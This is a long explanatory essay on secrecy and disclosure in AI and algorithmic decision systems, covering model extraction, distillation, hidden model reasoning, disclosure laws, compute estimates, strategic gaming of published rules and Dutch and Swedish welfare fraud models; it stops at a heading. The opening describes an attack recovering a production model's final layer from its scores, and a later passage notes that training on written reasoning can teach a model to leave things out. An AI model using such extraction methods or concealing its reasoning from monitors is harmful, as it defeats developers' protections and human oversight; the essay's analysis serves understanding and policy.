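A large language model has too many weights for anyone to work them all out from its scores, but exact scores can reveal part of its design. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of activations by a fixed table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent directions, however many tokens there are. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to find the width of two older OpenAI models, which is the length of that list, and to recover their final layer, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

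### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A large model developer's competitors usually want the model's abilities more than its exact weights. In distillation, they send the model many prompts, collect the answers and train their own model to reproduce them, raising the probability it gives to each token. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. When a competitor does it, the developer has in effect paid for part of the competitor's research.

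Written reasoning is especially useful for training one model on another's outputs. A final answer of "42" gives the student model only the result, while 3,000 tokens of reasoning also give it each step. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights. The model solved 47% of the problems from a US mathematics contest when trained by trial and error, and 73% when trained on about 800,000 examples produced largely with DeepSeek's much bigger R1 model. In the same year, academic researchers got strong results in competition mathematics by training a model on just 1,000 examples of reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models.

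OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users a summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning. Google showed Gemini's reasoning at first but replaced it with summaries in May 2025. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then began summarising longer reasoning with Claude 4. Elon Musk said that xAI obscured some of Grok 3's reasoning to prevent distillation. DeepSeek shows R1's reasoning in full.

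Good evidence supports the commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning, which is to prevent rivals from copying the model. DeepSeek's comparison shows how much a student model gains from training on another model's reasoning, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But hiding the reasoning only slows copying, since rivals can still train on the final answers or ask for worked solutions. Fear of copying also doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from an evaluator bound to confidentiality.

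The argument from monitoring is less direct. OpenAI wants the reasoning left unpolished so that signs of misbehaviour stay visible. If customers could read it, the company would face pressure to train away anything rude or embarrassing. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests that such training can teach a model to leave things out. That risk is a good reason not to train the reasoning to look acceptable, but it supports hiding the text only if the company could not resist the pressure. DeepSeek's choice to publish shows that a developer can at least try to resist it.

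Customers who can't see a model's full reasoning can't check the steps that led to an answer. OpenAI also charges developers who use its models for reasoning tokens they cannot read. The full text would not be a completely faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but a summary may leave out more.

### Disclosure laws and their exceptions

The EU and California now require developers to disclose some of this information, with different protections for their secrets.

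| Rule | What developers must disclose | Who sees it | Protection for secrets | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | Main sources of the training data | The public | Less detail about private data | Applies to new models since August 2025, to older ones from August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Architecture, size, training process, data, computing power and energy | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Officials must keep it confidential | Same dates; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
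| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training data, covering 12 topics | The public | No general exception for trade secrets | In force since January 2026; xAI has appealed |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and summaries of risk assessments | The public | Developers may redact secrets | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's arrangement resembles De Laat's proposal to give oversight bodies nearly everything and the public much less. Developers must fill in a standard form for the public summary, naming the large public datasets they used and, for data collected from websites, listing the top 10% of domains by amount of content. For data licensed from publishers, they need only say that they have such deals and what type of data the deals cover. A newspaper can therefore find out whether a developer copied a lot from its website, but not what a competing newspaper sold to the developer.

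California's AB 2013 requires less detail. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court describing the requirement as a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with topics including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued California over the law at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claims that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak.

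On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, while xAI's challenge to it continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company as calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". In July, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year. Its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

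xAI's argument has some force for an unusual dataset that rivals have overlooked, because knowing that a leading developer uses it would save them the cost of testing it. It is much weaker for a general statement that a model learned from public web pages and licensed books. Some of the material is also other people's work or personal data, and they have their own interest in knowing who used it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that such laws help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. How far this one does so depends on the summaries. Because the law has no general exception for trade secrets, developers have a reason to keep their summaries vague.

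California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary, but the state's attorney general may later be able to compare the two versions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

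### What outsiders got wrong about computing power

Because developers keep most figures secret, lawmakers and researchers rely on outsiders' estimates, some of which have been far off. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had also contacted a writer in March 2025 to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

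The usual formula for such estimates is simple:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the token and four more to work out how the weight should change. In models whose neurons are divided into experts, only the weights active for that token count. Estimating the total computation therefore requires the number of active weights and the number of training tokens, but the developer discloses neither.

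A discussion that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started after Kaplan's post shows how quickly errors add up. Vladimir Nesov, one of the participants, had guessed that Claude Opus 4 and its close successors took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, partly by working backwards from prices and assumed profit margins. The revised guess has a model about a third smaller and half as many tokens per weight:

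| | Active weights | Tokens per weight | Total tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The result is about a quarter as large because the size of the model enters the calculation twice, directly and through the number of tokens. Both versions are consistent with Anthropic's prices, given suitable assumptions about how efficiently it runs its chips, so prices alone could not have revealed the mistake.

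Such errors matter because governments use computing power to decide which models to regulate. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the definition, however capable they are. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks criticised a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ as about 100 times below leading models, days before Anthropic's disclosure. Most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than ten times that threshold. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, since Kaplan's statement does not cover every Claude model.

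backslashN worries about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a powerful model needs less computing power than the planners assumed, someone could train one on a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov replied that this depends on how much the most dangerous models need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest ones took more than 10²⁶. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the figures.

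Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. Because of this secrecy, the researchers had to rely on outside estimates to identify those companies. Ten of the 13 companies studied disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. No company reported adequately how far its training data overlap with its test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorised answers.

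Anthropic has become more open since then. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of its computing power by use. These disclosures are valuable, but the company decides when to make them. Its correction on training compute came as part of an argument over how to slow AI development, after outsiders had used the wrong figures for most of the year.

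### What open weights add

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. The files show the architecture and the exact number of weights, which answers several of the questions in the index. Researchers can record activations, disable neurons and retrain the model, as most of the work on reading neurons in Qwen and Llama required. They can also read all of the model's written reasoning. And they can keep their copy, so others can later repeat a result on exactly the same model, whereas a company that offers access only through its own servers can change or withdraw the model.

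The open models that researchers can study are also not far behind the strongest closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the four strongest models were closed and the next four open, and cited an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months. But findings about an open model may not apply to a closed one, since the two models can differ in training and design.

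A model's weights do not show where its behaviour came from. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's researchers could confirm the cause they suspected because they had the training data. Outsiders who found the same fault in an open model could see it in the activations but would usually have no training data to check. Without that data, they also couldn't tell whether the training set included a publisher's books or leaked test questions.

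Many companies that release their models' weights keep secret how they trained them. The five developers with open models scored higher on average in the transparency index than the other eight, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Only IBM released the code for training its model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its data and training code, so full release is possible, at least for a developer with no product to protect.

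## How publishing a detection rule changes behaviour

Companies that fear evasion, rather than copying, hide their rules from the people they judge. Those people could exploit a rule because most rules rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something the decision maker cares about but cannot observe. A lender can't know whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at her past payments. Gaming a rule means changing a proxy to get a better decision without changing what the proxy stands for.

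### The best response to a published rule

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school used this fact to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a model of gaming with two steps. First, the decision maker announces a rule f, which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal. Then each person, whose honest file would read x, changes it to whichever x′ maximises

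b × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where b is what passing is worth to her and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Someone who would pass anyway changes nothing. Someone who would fail makes the cheapest change that gets her through, provided it costs less than b.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 600, and that people whose honest score is 600 or more repay while the others do not. Passing is worth 10 to an applicant and each faked point costs 0.2, so nobody will fake more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 points. An applicant at 580 spends 4 to reach 600, but one at 540 would have to spend 12, so she gives up. Everyone from 550 up can therefore pass without a loss, though an applicant at exactly 550 only breaks even.

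The lender can shut out the fakers by publishing a mark of 650, which nobody below 600 can afford to reach. But an honest applicant at 610 now needs 40 more points and has to spend 8 to get them. If 200 applicants have honest scores spread evenly from 500 to 700, the results are roughly as follows:

| Published mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who have to pay | What the qualified pay in total |
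|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

Applicants spend a total of 250 whether the mark is 600 or 650. Fakers spend all of it when the mark is 600, and honest applicants spend it all when the mark is 650.

Hardt and colleagues look for the most accurate rule, which here is the mark of 650. They show that a program can find a nearly optimal rule from examples if costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. Without that restriction, the problem can be too hard to solve in practice. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

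### Who pays for a higher mark

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to pass. For the 100 qualified applicants in the example, the burden is 0 at a mark of 600, about 0.6 at 625 and 2.5 at 650. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, a decision maker who raises the mark to become more accurate always increases this burden. It therefore recommends considering intermediate marks. In the example, a mark of 625 keeps out half of the fakers and imposes about a quarter of the burden of a mark of 650.

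The burden can fall more heavily on one group because its qualified members have lower scores. In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the score required for a loan therefore widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. The scores and repayment records are real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to gain a point, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

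A group can also be worse off because its members pay more for each point. If they pay 0.4 per point instead of 0.2, they can add at most 25 points. When the pass mark is 650, members with honest scores between 600 and 625 can then no longer reach it, although they would repay.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off, though it doesn't show that this usually happens. A subsidy also makes faking easier for the group's unqualified members, which gives the decision maker a reason to raise the pass mark again.

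### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

The model assumes that people can buy a better score and that buying it improves nothing else. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this is true less often than companies and public agencies claim. By their account, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule uses a proxy with only a loose link to what the decision maker cares about.
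- People can change the proxy for less than a better decision is worth to them.
- They know enough about the rule to make the right change.
- The change does not improve what the proxy stands for.

The conditions give different answers for different variables:

| Variable | Link to what matters | Cost of changing it | What a person needs to know | What the change improves | Risk from disclosure |
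|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in a loan model | Loose | She can't change it, and the lender can check it | Irrelevant | Nothing | None |
| Payment history | Close | Months of paying on time | Very little, since most people can guess that it counts | Her reliability as a borrower | Low |
| Stated address | Loose | Nothing to misstate, a lot to move | Which addresses score well | Nothing | High if the lender takes her word, low if it checks |
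| Wording of an email | Loose | Almost nothing | Which words count | Nothing | High |

Rewording an email to get past the small spam filter can take little effort. The sender of "Click here, winner, for your free ticket" can keep every word and add "meeting" and "invoice" at the end. This lowers the score from 6.0 to 3.0, which is no longer above the threshold, so the email reaches the inbox.

Statements that nobody checks are also easy to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census began asking about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to look poorer. A lender that gets its information from employers or other banks is much harder to deceive.

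Disclosure can also encourage people to improve. An applicant who learns that late payments count against her may start paying on time, which makes her a safer borrower even if she does it only to get the loan. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a software company that screens job applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to. Anyone can subscribe to a magazine, but if the company switches to grades in software engineering courses and says so, applicants have a reason to study. Not every credit variable works this way, though. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to raise their scores.

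Cofone and Strandburg argue, more contentiously, that giving a decision rule false information can sometimes correct its errors. If a hiring model has learned to mark down certain names because past employers did, a qualified applicant who changes the name on her application may get the decision she deserved. The employer might still call this gaming, so a claim that people are gaming a system does not show that its decisions have become worse.

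Much of the information about a system does not help people game it. A prisoner who learns that a parole model predicts rearrest rather than violent crime cannot change what it predicts, but can argue that it should predict something else. Cofone and Strandburg would also often disclose where the data come from and which variables count, while withholding the weights. They add that a model with many variables is hard to game because a person would have to change several of them together. This is true for someone applying for one loan, but less convincing for a professional spammer who has the whole model, because a program can search for the combination of changes that takes the least effort, much as it would search for a counterfactual explanation.

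They also warn that decision makers have reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming. A company that relies on poor proxies really is easy to game, and secrecy keeps its customers from finding out how poor the proxies are.

### What hiding the rule can cost

Keeping a rule secret is meant to prevent gaming, but people usually learn something about it. Self-published romance authors have traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. In Germany, the organisers of a project asked people to donate their credit records to help reconstruct SCHUFA's secret score.

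Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people respond to a rule they only partly know. They define the price of opacity as

error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule − error rate when they respond to the published rule

If the price is positive, the decision maker would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose the lender sets its mark at 650, assuming that honest applicants with scores between 600 and 650 will raise them to 650, but keeps the mark secret. Applicants conclude from what their friends tell them that it is 640. Those who can raise their scores to 640 do so and stop there, and those already between 640 and 650 do nothing. The lender refuses them all. Only 10 of the 200 applicants have honest scores between 640 and 650, yet 50 qualified people are refused loans. The published rule would have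 made no mistakes, so secrecy raises the error rate by 50/200, or 25 percentage points. This increase is called the price of opacity.

A small error in the guess does so much damage because people who respond to a mark stop exactly where they think it is. If they had guessed 660 instead, only those between 600 and 610 would have given up, and the loss would have been 5 points. Many of the others would have gained more points than they needed.

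Opacity can also help the lender. If the lender leaves the mark at 600 and people believe it is 590, all 50 fakers stop at 590 and fail, which improves the lender's result by 25 points. Secrecy helps here because the lender had not raised the mark to allow for gaming, whereas in the earlier case it had done so before hiding the mark.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule leads to more mistakes overall if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. Hiding the rule can correct only the published rule's mistakes, and every other changed outcome is a new mistake, so the new mistakes outnumber the corrections.

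One study tested the effect of hiding a lender's decision rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who could change six variables, such as how much of their credit card limit they used. When the applicants had seen only a few of the lender's decisions, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even when each had seen 4,096 decisions, it reduced accuracy by about 4 points. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were rejected but would have been approved under a published rule.

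The simulation also used the site's real social network to decide whose results each applicant could see. One woman would have been approved on her true data, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She misjudged the rule, changed her file and was refused too. People with well-informed friends therefore have an advantage when the rule is secret.

These results are evidence against keeping a rule only partly secret. They apply to a lender that expects people to know the rule, hides it anyway and cannot predict what they will guess. If applicants had changed nothing, an ordinary model would have been 84% accurate, about as good as the published rule designed to withstand gaming, and applicants would have spent nothing. A lender that could keep its rule fully secret would have no reason to publish it for the sake of accuracy.

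*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who cannot see the current rule and so respond to an average of past rules. It finds that hiding the current rule can multiply the upper limit on the decision maker's mistakes by a factor that grows with the weight people give to older rules. This is a worst-case result, so mistakes may rise much less in practice.

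A decision maker can also publish part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study announcements that name several possible rules, one of which is real. They assume that people are so cautious that they change their files only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. Suppose a lender announces that the pass mark is somewhere between 600 and 650 and actually uses 600. People below 600 would need to reach 650 to be certain of passing, which none of them can afford, so none of them fakes. Qualified people between 600 and 650 may still pay for points because they don't know that they would pass anyway.

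In a simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, publishing a single rule built to withstand gaming gave 88.4% accuracy. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and three raised it to 99.2%. They designed the data to show that such a gain is possible. A less cautious applicant might prepare for only the most likely rule, which would undo some of the benefit.

### Why a detection rule has no key

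In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Engineers now state Kerckhoffs's principle more generally, saying that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The key is a short piece of secret information, such as a random number of 128 binary digits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a guess that is almost right doesn't help an attacker. If the key leaks, its owner can choose another at once. Because the design is public, anyone can study it and report its flaws.

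By this standard, secret scoring rules are badly designed. Hardt and colleagues say that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because a rule can leak and outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. But a detection rule usually has no separate key that its owner could keep secret while publishing the rest, because the weights are both the method and the secret.

The weights and pass mark also make a poor secret key. A close guess is nearly as useful as the exact value, since an applicant who believes the mark is 655 when it is 650 still passes and wastes 1. Someone who can try different scores and see the results needs only about ten attempts to find a mark anywhere between 0 and 1,000, because each result halves the remaining range. The lender also can't replace its weights with random ones, because the model would become less accurate. For example, in a spam filter the word "winner"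 has a weight of +2.5 because it is common in spam, and a filter with a different weight would make more mistakes.

Companies often retrain their models as people learn to game them. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining could perform badly, and it settled on a stable rule slowly or not at all.

Some systems keep only a small part secret. Cofone and Strandburg quote a 2014 account of the discussion site Reddit, which published all its code except a component called "vote fuzzing", which it withheld to stop automated spam accounts from attacking its ratings. Somebody could still work out the hidden method.

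### Random checks

A random draw can serve the same purpose as a secret key. Suppose the lender publishes its cutoff score of 600 and announces that it will investigate one applicant in ten, chosen at random. Applicants can know everything about the procedure except who will be drawn, and knowing the result of one draw doesn't help them predict the next.

If q is the chance of a check, F is the penalty for a fake and d is the number of points someone fakes, her expected gain is

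(1 − q) × 10 − q × F − 0.2d

With q = 10% and F = 90, this is 9 − 9 − 0.2d, so faking even one point loses money. If the only penalty were losing the loan, the lender would have to check 98% of applicants to deter someone who needs a single point. Random checks therefore need a penalty that people take seriously and investigators who can recognise a fake. Such checks work poorly against a spammer who can abandon one account and open another.

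Cofone and Strandburg recount the argument that if a tax authority's criteria for audits became public, people who did not meet them would cheat more. Choosing people at random avoids this problem because everyone still runs some risk of an audit. It also gives the authority a representative sample, from which it can estimate how much cheating its other methods miss. The drawback is that most of the people it investigates will be honest.

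There is some evidence that such checks work. From 2003, Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal money. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2018 that having been audited reduced a municipality's later corruption by about 8%. This effect is modest, and it does not measure how much the lottery deterred corruption across all municipalities.

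The decision itself can also be partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to published rules that give each person a probability of passing. In the lending example, the chance could rise steadily from 0% at a score of 575 to 100% at 625, so each extra point would add 2 percentage points. Passing is worth 10, so that increase is worth 0.2, which is exactly what the point costs. Nobody has a reason to fake, and honest people pay nothing. The lender would make about 12 mistakes among the 200 applicants, compared with 50 at a fixed mark of 600. But it would have to tell some qualified people that they had been rejected by chance.

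### Rules built on variables that are costly to fake

A lender can also make faking more expensive. If it checks documents so thoroughly that each point costs 1 instead of 0.2, nobody can afford to fake more than 10 points, and a cutoff of 610 is enough to exclude unqualified applicants. The total cost to qualified applicants falls from 250 to 50, even if they also have to pay the higher price per point. It falls further if honest applicants can prove their position cheaply. Cofone and Strandburg consider a proxy good if it costs little for people who have the quality in question and a lot for those who don't.

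Björkegren and colleagues tested such a design in Kenya, where lenders were already using phone data to decide on small loans. They recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. In some weeks the app paid them to change one kind of behaviour, which let the researchers estimate how hard each kind was to manipulate. For every extra US cent offered per text message, people sent about 25 more texts a week. When the offer was instead for each different person they called during working hours, an extra cent raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, which depend on what other people do.

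The researchers then built these costs into the rule. In a simplified version with one variable, a person who gets a reward of β for each unit of some behaviour, and whose cost rises with the square of the change, maximises

βx′ − (k/2)(x′ − x)²

where k measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The best choice is x′ = x + β/k. A weight of 2 on a behaviour with k = 4 therefore shifts it by 0.5. Instead of choosing the weights that best fit people's ordinary behaviour, the researchers chose those that would predict best after everyone had shifted in this way. Behaviours that are easy to fake tend to get smaller weights.

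Manipulation does damage because some people find it easier than others. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so a high reading could come from either a high earner or someone skilled at manipulation. If everyone shifted their readings by the same amount, the decision maker could subtract the shift.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for tasks such as using their phones like someone with a high income. It showed some of them how the rule worked. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% on average, and that of rules designed to account for manipulation by about 8%.

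This is better evidence than a simulation because people were trying to beat a real rule for money. But the prizes were small, and the participants had only weeks to find new tricks. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variance in income, so the result may not carry over to a lender with better data. The figures date from 2020, and the researchers have since revised the study as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

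Such a rule needs variables that predict well and are hard to fake, and some decision makers have few of them. A lender can use years of repayment records supplied by other companies. The sender of an email chooses every word in it, so a spam filter has to rely more on things the sender cannot quickly change, such as the reputation of the address it comes from.

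## Secret selection rules in welfare, tax, spam and misuse detection

Public agencies and companies defend secrecy about systems ranging from welfare checks to spam filters by arguing that people would game them if they knew the rules. Several of these systems have become at least partly public, which makes it possible to compare what their owners withheld and why, what became known, and whether people then evaded the rules.

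### A Dutch system that the court could not check

SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It linked records from different public bodies and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including work, housing, property and taxes.

When civil society groups sued, the State gave only an outline of how SyRI worked. Each risk indicator that applied to a person added points, rarer indicators added more, and anyone above a preset cut-off became a potential hit. The State refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It also insisted that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts, not a self-learning system. The judges said in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human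 Rights* (2020) that they could not tell whether that description was true, because the State had given them no information to check it against.

The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify such a system, but found that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. Outsiders could not verify that the indicators were valid, or check whether the system picked people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Such bias was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. People did not automatically learn that they were the subject of a risk report, which could stay on file for two years.

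The judges objected to secrecy without compensating safeguards, and noted that no independent body reviewed each project in advance. They did not order the State to publish the model, and might therefore have accepted a secret model with such a review.

The State did not support its argument about gaming with evidence. While parliament was considering the law, the government had itself given examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grows very fast in one year, or a couple who live together but are registered at different addresses. The court's account of the refusal mentions nobody who had used such information to escape detection. Escaping detection would also have been hard, because SyRI compared records from several agencies and a person would have had to make them all agree.

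### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year the city selected those with the highest scores for investigation, on average 1,000 people. Some investigators only checked documents, but others visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the model as part of more than a hundred records requests in eight European countries. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), an account by one of the journalists, says that Rotterdam and authorities in all the other countries relied on legal exemptions for information whose release would hinder their checks. Rotterdam released its source code early but withheld the trained model, the file that calculates the scores. The dispute lasted a year. At the appeal hearing in September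 2022, the committee's chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand it over.

The city still refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising them instead. But the code of the web page containing the charts included the actual records, without names or postcodes. The journalists therefore had every part of the system, which they describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues).

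The model used 315 input variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 boosted decision trees, each with up to nine questions. To test the effect of gender, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. They repeated the test for the other variables. Being young, female or a parent raised a person's score, as did money problems, addiction and poor Dutch.

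These tests show which facts counted against people in the model. They do not show whether women, for example, committed fraud more often, because the city did not release outcomes by group. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection, so if random checks found fraud in 20 cases out of 100, the model would find it in 30. An outside expert called its performance "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for such an intrusive system. Rotterdam's code included a script for testing whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

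The journalists called the gaming argument "completely baseless" because most of the variables were facts that people can hardly change, and the most influential was age. That is fair for most of the 315 variables, though a few may have been easier to influence. The release can't settle the matter, because Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results.

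Another Dutch scoring system lasted much longer. The national employment agency made a fraud scorecard available to municipalities more than two decades ago, and they used it to score hundreds of thousands of people. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that the scorecard's variables and weights lacked a sound basis. It was officially phased out in 2020, but some municipalities kept using software with the same scoring method.

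### Sweden's refusals

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a learned model to flag claims for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refusals by the agency. It would not disclose the model's code, its input variables or even how many people it had flagged, saying this could help fraudsters game the system. When the reporters asked, as an experiment, for figures already published in the agency's annual reports, the agency refused that request too.

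The agency's independent supervisor then released data that the agency had withheld. The data covered 6,129 parents investigated in 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 chosen at random. The random group provides a baseline for how often people make mistakes. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the two groups fared equally.

| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of a wrong flag for someone who made no mistake | Share of flags that were right |
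|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign against Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree against a degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below against above the median | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

The agency has a partial defence in the last column, which shows that the model was right somewhat more often when it flagged people with a foreign background than when it flagged others. But people in that group who had made no mistake were still far more likely to be investigated. The defence doesn't apply to women, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample.

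The agency estimated that parents intentionally defrauded it of 800 million kronor (about €69 million) a year, and it used this figure to justify both its new powers and its secrecy. It took a random sample of claims and counted every claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. By that standard, nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share fell to just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two, saying that this would make fraud easier. The cut-off was part of an estimate and did not decide whom the agency investigated, so it is hard to see how explaining it would help anyone commit fraud.

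Computer Weekly reported that the supervisor had found in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, and that a former data protection officer at the agency had warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people. The agency stopped using the model in the summer of 2025, soon after the data protection authority opened an inquiry. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case because the processing the authority had wanted to examine had ended, without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

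Since October 2025 the agency has used a different kind of check for sickness benefit, and it is more open about this one. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) explains that the agency uses a rule-based profile to find people who may have worked during the period their benefit covered, then asks the tax authority whether an employer reported paying them for that time. The agency can safely describe this comparison because claimants can't edit their employers' reports, but the plan does not list the rules for selecting cases. The government gave the agency until 2 November 2026 to report how well the check works, and the agency promises in the plan to count the investigations that find no error.

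Sweden has not decided how much further such checks should go. In July 2026 the government appointed an inquiry into agencies' use of personal data to prevent incorrect payments, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026).

### France publishes a model still in use

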